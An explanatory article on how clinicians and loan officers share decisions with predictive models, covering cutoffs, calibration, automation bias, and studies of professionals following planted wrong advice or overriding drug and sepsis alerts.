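# Designing handoffs between people and predictive models in healthcare and lending

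## What a handoff is and the two ways it fails

Many hospitals and lenders pair a professional with a predictive model. The model is a statistical formula or neural network fitted to past cases. It uses the facts of a new case to estimate a probability, such as the chance that a chest X-ray shows disease or that a borrower will default. A clinician or loan officer then usually makes the final decision. A handoff is the point at which a decision, or part of one, passes between the model and the person, together with the rules for which one assesses the case first and which assessment stands when they differ.

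Two invented cases show how this works. A 61-year-old man has a chest X-ray. The hospital's model receives only the image and returns a 0.5% probability of a finding that needs follow-up. The hospital flags anything above 10%, so the image reaches the radiologist without a flag. The radiologist notices a faint opacity in the upper left lung. The referring doctor's note mentions weight loss but no cough or fever. From the image and the note alone, the radiologist would have put the chance of something serious at about even and asked for a CT scan. But the score is very low and the worklist is long, so the radiologist signs the image off as normal.

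A bakery applies for a $50,000 loan. The bank's model uses the owner's credit history and two years of accounts to estimate a 24% probability of default. The bank's cutoff is 20%, so the model recommends that the loan officer decline. The officer has met the owner, knows that roadworks closed the street for most of last summer, and has seen a new contract to supply a local school. The officer approves the loan.

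Both professionals knew something that the model did not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) call this contextual information in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 227 radiologists. In their example, which is much like the X-ray case, an opacity may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely. Lenders use the term soft information for much the same thing. The radiologist set this information aside and the loan officer acted on it, which made the loan an override, meaning a final decision by a person that departs from the model's recommendation.

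### The common forms

In both cases the model's output was advice, and a person made the decision. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the typical role of the clinical AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. It is also common at small banks, according to *Credit Card Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. At small banks with few applications, underwriters tend to treat the score as one input among many.

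The person can also decide first and have the model check the decision. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of physicians working with a customized chatbot, one group formed their own assessments using conventional references, pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its second opinion, and then chose whether to revise their answers. Another group could use the system from the start. Having physicians answer first leaves a record of what they thought before seeing any advice.

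Large retail lenders mostly use a filter. The software approves applications with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends borderline ones to underwriters, which the OCC handbook calls a "gray zone" strategy. The general name for this is selective automation, in which the model decides some cases alone and a person handles the rest. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a news report from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a proposed equivalent in radiology, a screening system that would clear normal images and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist. A filter changes the kind of work people do as well as the amount, because underwriters see only the applications for which the score is least decisive.

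Finally, the model may decide every case while a person hears appeals. Some banks approve or reject applicants by score alone, and if such a bank lets refused applicants ask for a second look, a person reviews only the cases where they ask. Applicants who were wrongly refused have a reason to appeal, but those who received loans they cannot repay do not, so the reviewer sees mistaken refusals and almost never sees mistaken approvals.

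An institution can use several of these forms at once. The RSNA report describes a hypothetical trauma centre where software reads chest X-rays first overnight, and the doctor reads them first when there are residents to teach.

### Four possible outcomes

When a model's output amounts to a recommendation, such as "follow up" or "decline", the recommendation can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or reject it.

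| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Error. **Excessive second-guessing**, if it happens often enough to make decisions worse |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error. **Over-deference**, if the person could have known better | Correct decision: the override was worth having |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, call the two errors under-reliance and over-reliance. Both terms describe what people do, whether or not they trust the model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A loan officer who distrusts the model but follows it for lack of time to question its output therefore still belongs in the left-hand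 column.

Suppose a scan six months later finds a tumour in the man's lung, and the bakery defaults in its second year. The radiologist then falls in the bottom left of the table and the loan officer in the top right. The conditions in those two boxes matter, though. If the opacity had been invisible and the doctor's note blank, the radiologist would still have followed wrong advice, but nobody could have known better, and the fault would lie with the model. And one bad loan does not show that the officer overrides too much, because that has to be judged over many decisions.

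The table also shows why the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the model's recommendation, is so uninformative. Suppose two radiologists each read 100 images with a model that is wrong on ten of them, and both agree with it 90 times. One rejects the ten wrong recommendations and gets every case right. The other rejects ten correct recommendations, follows all ten wrong ones, and gets 80 cases right. Raees and Papangelis add that a person who agrees with the model may already have held the same view, in which case the advice had no influence.

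### Scores, cutoffs and what each error costs

Most recommendations are based on a score, which is useful to a decision-maker only if it can be taken at face value. A score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases scored 20% turn out positive. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, write this as Pr(ω = 1 | θ) = θ, where θ is the score and ω is the truth, 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one.

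A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 2% of all patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a score of 2% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help identify who is sick. Calibration does make the error rate predictable. Anyone who picks the likelier answer will be right 95% of the time on cases scored 95%, but only 55% of the time on cases scored 55%. Selective automation relies on this. It lets the model decide cases where one answer is much likelier and sends the rest to a person.

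Someone has to choose a cutoff to turn a score into a recommendation, and every cutoff produces two kinds of error. In medicine, these are false alarms (flagging a healthy patient) and misses (failing to flag a sick one). In lending, they are wrong approvals (lending to someone who defaults) and wrong rejections (refusing someone who would have repaid). Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

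Where the cutoff belongs depends on what each error costs. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use for their radiologists, a person should act when the odds that the condition is present exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss:

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, a scan is justified once the odds of a tumour exceed one to nine, a probability of 10%. The invented hospital uses this as its flagging threshold. If a repaid loan earns the bank $6,000 and a default loses it $24,000, the bank should decline a loan once the odds of default exceed one to four, a probability of 20%.

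Real lenders reason in a similar way, if less explicitly. Banks set cutoffs based on how much risk they are willing to take, according to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits. The OCC handbook gives the example of a bank that will tolerate a delinquency rate of about 6%. With a cutoff of 200 on its own scorecard, the bank keeps 1,500 of 2,500 borrowers, and 5.7% of those 1,500 fall behind. Neither calculation includes the harm to an applicant who is wrongly rejected. If a bakery closes because it couldn't get a loan, the closure appears in the bank's accounts, at most, as $6,000 not earned.

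These figures also make it hard to tell from a single loan whether the advice in the table was "right" or "wrong". Of 100 bakeries scored at 24%, 76 will repay, so the advice to decline any one of them will probably look mistaken afterwards. The advice is still sound, because the bank would lose $120,000 by lending to all 100. A fair test of the loan officer therefore has to cover many overrides. If the officer approves 100 applicants with that score and only 12 default, the bank makes $240,000 and the officer's soft information has improved on the score. If 24 default, the soft information has added nothing.

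### Giving the model too much weight, or too little

Over-deference and excessive second-guessing describe decisions. Two related terms describe the weighing that comes before them. Automation bias means giving the model's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, relative to one's own information, and automation neglect means giving it less. Agarwal and colleagues make this precise with a formula for how a person combines the two sources:

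log-odds after seeing the score = b × (evidence in the score) + d × (log-odds from one's own information)

Someone who weighs everything correctly has b and d both equal to 1, provided they allow for the overlap between what they saw and what the model processed. Automation bias means that b is greater than d, and automation neglect means that b is less than d.

The X-ray case shows how much can depend on b. The radiologist began at even odds. Suppose 2% of patients have something serious, so that a score of 0.5% is good reason to divide those odds by four. That leaves odds of one to four, or a 20% probability, which is well above the 10% line, so the patient should have a scan. With b at 2 and d at 1, the radiologist instead divides the odds by sixteen, arrives at about 6%, and sends the patient home. The radiologist gave the opacity and the note their full weight, but gave the score twice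 the weight it should have had. The same habit would cause no mistakes on the many images where the model is right, which is one reason it can be hard to notice.

### Where the ideas come from

People worried about both failures before clinics and banks used machine learning. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills did the opposite and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named these patterns misuse and disuse, terms that researchers still use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, commonly because of false alarms.

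They traced many of those false alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. If 20 of every 1,000 X-rays show something that needs follow-up, and the model flags 18 of them along with a tenth of the 980 clear images, the radiologist receives 116 flags. About five in six are false. A cutoff can be reasonable given the harm a miss would do and still produce so many false alarms that the person receiving the flags learns to dismiss them.

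Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied another cause of disuse. In their first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well MBA students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts beside the true results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. Choosing the model was worth $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts, yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the paper's five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model err reduced confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human err clearly reduced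 confidence in the human in only one.

People now use the term "algorithm aversion" for almost any reluctance to use a model, which is broader than these experiments support. The participants were students and online workers with no special knowledge of the cases, and they made a single choice between model and human. That differs from a loan officer departing from a score on one application because of a contract that was not in the model's data. The aversion is also not universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment.

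Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, the category that bears most directly on the design of handoffs. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. They argued that this can promote both misuse and disuse. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the radiologist experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have made a similar case about radiology. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar told the RSNA. He and Topol propose giving software and radiologists separate roles.

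Rajpurkar and Topol argued in an editorial that an unclear division of labour contributes to both over-deference and excessive second-guessing, because a person who does not know which part of the judgment is theirs has no good rule for when to defer to the model. The editorial did not test this claim. If it is right, settling who judges what should reduce both errors together. If clearer roles only trade one error for the other, the claim is wrong.

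## How often clinicians and loan officers follow wrong advice

How often professionals follow wrong advice is hard to observe in ordinary practice, because a good model is seldom wrong and nobody knows at the time which of its outputs are wrong. Researchers therefore deliberately give professionals wrong advice and measure how much their performance falls. Clinicians in these experiments often followed the wrong advice, sometimes after reaching the right answer by themselves. The experiments are a poor guide to how often this happens at work, since most of them used advice that was wrong in 30% to 50% of cases. There is very little evidence of this kind for loan officers.

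### A chatbot with planted mistakes

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

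Three physicians then graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), they marked the plausibility of the diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final choice and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. On the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

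Those averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the advice given to the flawed-advice group was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three sound cases, it must have averaged about 62% on the three bad ones, 23 points lower. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the scores of physicians who read the bad advice may have dropped by more than 23 points.

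All participants received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but they were still prone to error after 20 hours of it. The follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried changing the display instead.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, objected that the result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information and not automation bias. A physician who reads a confident, mistaken note from a colleague will probably do worse too. The trial cannot separate the two explanations because both of its groups had ChatGPT. It would have needed another group of physicians who received the same flawed text under a human consultant's name. Any extra harm under ChatGPT's name would then be an effect of the machine as a source, while equal harm would mean the trial had measured how doctors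 respond to bad advice in general.

An older experiment by Gaube and colleagues came closer to that design. People wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, according to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). This supports Zwaan and colleagues, at least against the idea that doctors are especially prone to follow wrong advice from machines.

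How much it matters whether a colleague would have swayed the physicians equally depends on what "automation bias" means. Agarwal and colleagues define it by how a person weighs the score against their own information, which makes the comparison with a colleague irrelevant. To show automation bias in that sense, the trial needed a group who worked without any AI, because only unaided answers can be used to measure how useful the physicians' own information was. Patients are no better off under either definition, but the remedy could differ. If doctors follow wrong advice from any confident source, warnings about the particular failings of chatbots will do little, and the hospital would do better to check the advice before anyone sees it.

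A similar trial in Pakistan did include a group without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training worked through up to six cases in the same 75 minutes. Those with only conventional references scored 42.6%, and those who also had a language model scored 71.4%. The 42.6% is not a baseline for Qazi and colleagues' trial, because the physicians were different and the cases may have been too. Still, it makes it quite possible that the doctors in their trial whose advice was wrong half the time did better than they would have done alone. The model by itself also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who were using it. Relying heavily on the model would therefore have worked well in that trial, but it would have lowered a doctor's score in the trial with planted errors.

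### Worse than working alone

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in December 2023. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73% of the time on two cases without AI. Their accuracy rose to 75.9% when they saw an ordinary model's predictions, and fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. Adding an explanation to the biased predictions made no significant difference.

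These clinicians would have done better to ignore the biased model. They did 11.3 points worse with it, but only 2.9 points better with the good one. If effects of this size held in practice, a hospital would need about four patients for whom the model works normally to make up for each one for whom it is biased. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that a model can be biased by patient demographics, so most had no reason to look for a pattern in its mistakes.

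### Acting on a false flag and missing what has no flag

Over-deference takes two forms, which call for different precautions. An error of commission is acting on a wrong flag, such as recalling a healthy woman for tests because software marked her mammogram. An error of omission is failing to act because the model raised no flag, as the radiologist did in the invented X-ray case. A loan officer who rejects a sound business because of a bad score makes an error of commission. One who approves an application because of a good score, despite an obvious hole in the accounts, makes an error of omission.

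Errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, have long been documented in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as showing an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

In the best-known experiment on mammograms, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, while seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was right on all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. The group sizes below come from an RSNA press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy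 on Mammogram* (2023).

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drops in accuracy are very large, but they compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Correct suggestions presumably account for some of the 80% in the middle column, and the figures don't show how the same readers would have rated the 12 images without advice. The table also measures accuracy rather than how often readers followed the advice, and a reader who rejected a wrong category could still have chosen another wrong one. The difference between the rows is easier to interpret because every group saw the same kind of advice. Inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow the suggestion when it was too high, which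 is an error of commission.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they assessed the same 60 with prompts from commercial software. The researchers had picked the set to contain 14 cancers the software missed and 14 healthy cases it wrongly marked.

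On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on those images with the software, 0.44 per second against 0.47. On the healthy cases with false prompts, the readers improved, correctly clearing 21% unaided and 39% with the software. So the software's mistakes produced many errors of omission but, on balance, no extra errors of commission.

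Experience may explain why this differs from the earlier result. A good radiologist can look at a spot the software has marked and dismiss it, but a missing prompt leaves them with no particular spot to examine. Readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second session, which would also make them catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. The eye-tracking is some evidence against that, since *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that viewing behaviour changed only where the software was wrong. Or readers may have been following the software in both kinds of case. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three prompts, which had suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only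 two did so with the prompts. A score of 10% may well have reassured them.

Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors set their thresholds to minimize missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false prompt. These thresholds produce more prompts, and cases with four or more took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. Parasuraman and Riley's work on false alarms also gives reason to expect that readers who see too many false prompts will start to ignore prompts.

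Radiologists may still do better with AI overall. Suppose the software misses ten cancers in every 100. At the rates Taib and colleagues measured, readers alone would catch seven of those ten, and readers with the software about four. The software can make up for those three lost cancers by helping readers find more of the other 90, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers of 150 mammograms told cancers from healthy cases better, on average, with AI support than without. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane cites another study from July 2026 in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

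### Giving up a right answer

In most of these experiments, we can only infer that the person could have known better. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment, led by Pesapane, that avoids this problem. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category so that they were wrong but still plausible. The radiologists saw the recommendation first in some cases, and in others they gave their own reading first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation.

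When the altered recommendation came first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases, or 36%. When it came second, they abandoned a correct reading to follow it in 61 of 180, or 34%. Those 61 decisions are clear cases of over-deference, because the radiologist had already given the right answer. The rates were lower for the most experienced radiologists than for the least experienced (30% against 42% when the advice came first), but each group had only two radiologists, so the comparison is weak. Half of the images showed cancer, and Pesapane and colleagues do not present the figures as an estimate of how often this happens in screening.

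People can also keep the right finding but still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors training in breast imaging saw false risk estimates, then gave a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly, they changed the plan to fit the estimate. An audit of only what the trainees wrote about the image would have missed these errors in the plan, which is the part that affects the patient.

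### When the patients' outcomes contradict the model

All of these experiments are brief, and doctors might stop trusting a bad model once they saw how patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 less sensitive. The participant chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since both groups responded identically.

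In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of those with the unfavourable label. This difference would have meant about five fewer recoveries per physician among the 30 patients in the second group. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. They rated it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, but the correct answer was 50 for both.

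The physicians were almost exactly right about the patients the AI had rated lower, probably in part because they had treated about half of them and could compare the treated with the untreated. The average physician followed the AI's label and left only three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. That gave physicians almost no chance to see how such patients fared without the drug, which would have shown them that the label was wrong.

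That explanation is incomplete, because the 118 physicians in the second experiment did worse. The drug had no effect in this experiment, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "less sensitive" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. They left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, which was enough to see that most patients recovered without the drug.

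Vinas and colleagues concede that some of this may have been sensible. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had told the physicians whether the AI was validated, and doctors learn to respect established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the treatment choices better than the ratings. A doctor may reasonably begin by following the label, and the treatment figures average over all 60 patients, including the first few. The physicians gave their ratings at the end, after seeing every outcome. Like the chatbot trial, however, the study had no group that received the labels from a human source. In earlier experiments by Vinas and colleagues, false labels misled members of the public in the same way, although the instructions had not presented those labels as the work of an AI, so here too the effect may not depend on the advice coming from a machine.

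In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability had a significant effect on how they treated patients. A questionnaire about trust is therefore unlikely to help a hospital identify doctors who defer too readily to AI.

### What the lending studies can and cannot show

Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied 37,449 risk ratings of business borrowers at a large US bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard gave each borrower a preliminary rating from 1 (low risk) to 15 (high risk). A bank manager then set the final rating after reviewing the preliminary one, other financial data, and soft information such as how well the borrower's management had handled a downturn. A machine-learning program trained on these records reproduced the manager's exact rating 96% of the time.

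The managers were not rubber-stamping the scorecard, since they changed its rating in about 45% of cases, mostly to a higher risk. The program also had the financial data and the soft information, and when Harding and Vasconcelos removed the scorecard rating, it still matched the managers 94.6% of the time. A manager can be predictable and still often disagree with the scorecard, for example by adding a notch of risk to every firm with weak management. The 96% figure may overstate the program's accuracy, because the average borrower appears in the data eight or nine times and the program may partly have recognized firms it had already seen.

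A more basic limit is that the study cannot show whether managers deferred too much to the scorecard. Harding and Vasconcelos did not examine whether the loans were repaid, partly because there were only 359 defaults. Without repayment outcomes, we cannot tell which scorecard ratings were wrong, or whether a manager who accepted a wrong one should have known better. The nearest thing to a warning sign is that the program matched 91.2% of the managers' ratings in 2010 and 96.4% in 2018. This could mean that managers had come to rely more on the scorecard or that the scorecard had improved, and the data cannot show which.

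In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran lending experiments with online workers rather than loan officers. The participants estimated how likely loan applicants were to default, with help from a model. They were poor at judging the model's accuracy and their own, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. This is bad calibration rather than blind trust, because people who cannot tell good advice from bad will also reject some of the good advice. The participants had not met the applicants or worked in a bank, so they lacked the soft information that gives a loan officer grounds to disagree.

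There is less direct evidence on loan officers than on clinicians. The medical experiments routinely observe clinicians accepting recommendations that the researchers know to be wrong, but neither of these studies observed working lenders doing so. Harding and Vasconcelos note that most research has gone into producing the preliminary rating and little into how officers adjust it. They also cite an experiment at a large bank in which most managers did not change their beliefs after seeing an algorithm's predictions, which gives little sign that lenders defer heavily to models.

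The medical results are not enough to estimate how often loan officers follow wrong advice. The size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The physicians in the drug experiments also saw every outcome immediately, whereas a loan officer may wait years to see a default and never learns that a business declined on the model's advice would have repaid. A bank could still use the clinical design by giving officers files on old loans with known outcomes, altering some of the scores, and counting how often the officers follow the altered scores.

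## How often they reject or ignore right advice

Doctors override most of the warnings that prescribing software gives them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drugs that interact badly and found an overall override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Many alerts are wrong or warn about something the doctor already knows, so we also need the share of overrides that were justified to tell how often doctors wrongly reject advice.

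Most of these alerts come from fixed rules about drugs, not from a predictive model. They are still useful here because researchers have studied doctors' responses to them since about 2000, far longer than responses to newer models.

### How many overrides are justified

To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers usually take a sample, read the patients' charts and compare the doctor's reason with written criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and depended heavily on the kind of alert. In each of the seven studies that rated allergy alerts separately, at least 83% of overrides were judged appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the share was zero in one study of intensive care and 84% in another.

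Each research team wrote its own criteria for judging overrides, and hospitals differ in which alerts they switch on, which may explain that spread. Careless judging does not explain it, since reviewers within a study agreed closely. In the newer review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the share of overrides judged inappropriate was no more consistent, ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

The override rate alone doesn't measure how often doctors reject right advice, as two studies of American outpatients from 2009 to 2011 show. Slight and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts. Doctors overrode 60% of them, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. Cho and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, examined 4,120 alerts about drugs that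 can endanger patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78% of them, but reviewers judged only 29% of the sampled overrides appropriate, mostly those where the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily.

If the samples were typical, doctors wrongly rejected about 19% of all drug-interaction alerts (32% of the 60% they overrode) and 55% of all kidney alerts (71% of the 78% they overrode). The rate of wrong rejection was almost three times as high for kidney alerts, although the override rate was less than a third higher. The 19% may be too high, because Slight and colleagues sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode most often.

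Wrongly rejecting alerts seems to hurt patients. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues collected checked for drug injuries after inappropriate overrides, and all five reported an increase. The alerts may still be worth having despite the high override rates. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of evidence on patient safety, links prescribing systems with such alerts to fewer medication errors. The evidence that they prevent harm is weaker. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, found only eight eligible studies that compared care with and without interaction alerts.

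### Why a good model can produce mostly false alerts

Another reason to expect many overrides of predictive models is that when a condition is rare, most alerts are false even if the model is good. In the invented X-ray example, five in six flags were wrong. The best-documented real case is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early.

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and independent tests then gave very uneven results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROC values from 0.47 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

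Criticism of the 2018 model is now partly out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, although more than 100 organizations still used the original. They tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, and the new version did better in all four. The table shows the new version's results when the cutoff is set to flag 60% of the patients who developed sepsis.

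| Health system | Patients who developed sepsis | AUROC | Patients without sepsis who were flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, in Cleveland, yet about four in five of its flags there were false. Of every 10,000 patients, 180 developed sepsis and the model flagged 108 of them. It also flagged 4% of the other 9,820, which is 393 people. In general:

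share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × incidence) / (sensitivity × incidence + false-alarm rate × (1 − incidence))

For MetroHealth this gives 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.0393), or about 22%, which differs from the 20% in the table because of rounding. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half of the flags would have been right at the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

A doctor at MetroHealth who used the model perfectly, examining every flagged patient and correctly clearing everyone without sepsis, would therefore dismiss about 80% of the alerts. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 80% of the time but would lose all the benefit of the 108 correct flags. The two doctors' override rates, about 80% and 100%, would differ much less than the care their patients received.

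Whether an alert is right also depends on the action it recommends. Suppose that missing a case of sepsis is 50 times as bad as spending a few minutes on an unnecessary check. By the cutoff rule given earlier, a check is worthwhile once the probability of sepsis passes about 2%. At MetroHealth one flag in five is correct, so a nurse should check every flagged patient, even though most won't have sepsis. If the alert instead recommends immediate antibiotics, and giving them needlessly is a third as bad as missing a case, the probability has to pass 25%. A flag at MetroHealth would not justify antibiotics without some other sign of infection.

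Repeated alerts add to the burden on staff because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case arising within the next 12 hours. Muting an alert for eight hours after it first appears reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Ignoring every alert, however, would mean losing some early warnings. When the model was right, its first alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered a test or antibiotic that suggested they had recognized the problem. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the earlier warning saved lives.

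False alarms made up an even larger share of flags in a test with a cutoff that caught more cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians the scores. At a cutoff that caught 82% of sepsis cases, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis by the definition used to train the model. The share was 6.8% under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, by which sepsis was less than half as common. A doctor who dismissed an alert could therefore be wrong by one accepted definition and right by another.

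### Whether doctors are tired of alerts

Hospitals often blame overrides on alert fatigue, in which frequent or irrelevant alerts lead people to dismiss important ones too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook true alerts along with false ones. If so, a high override rate is dangerous even where most overrides are correct.

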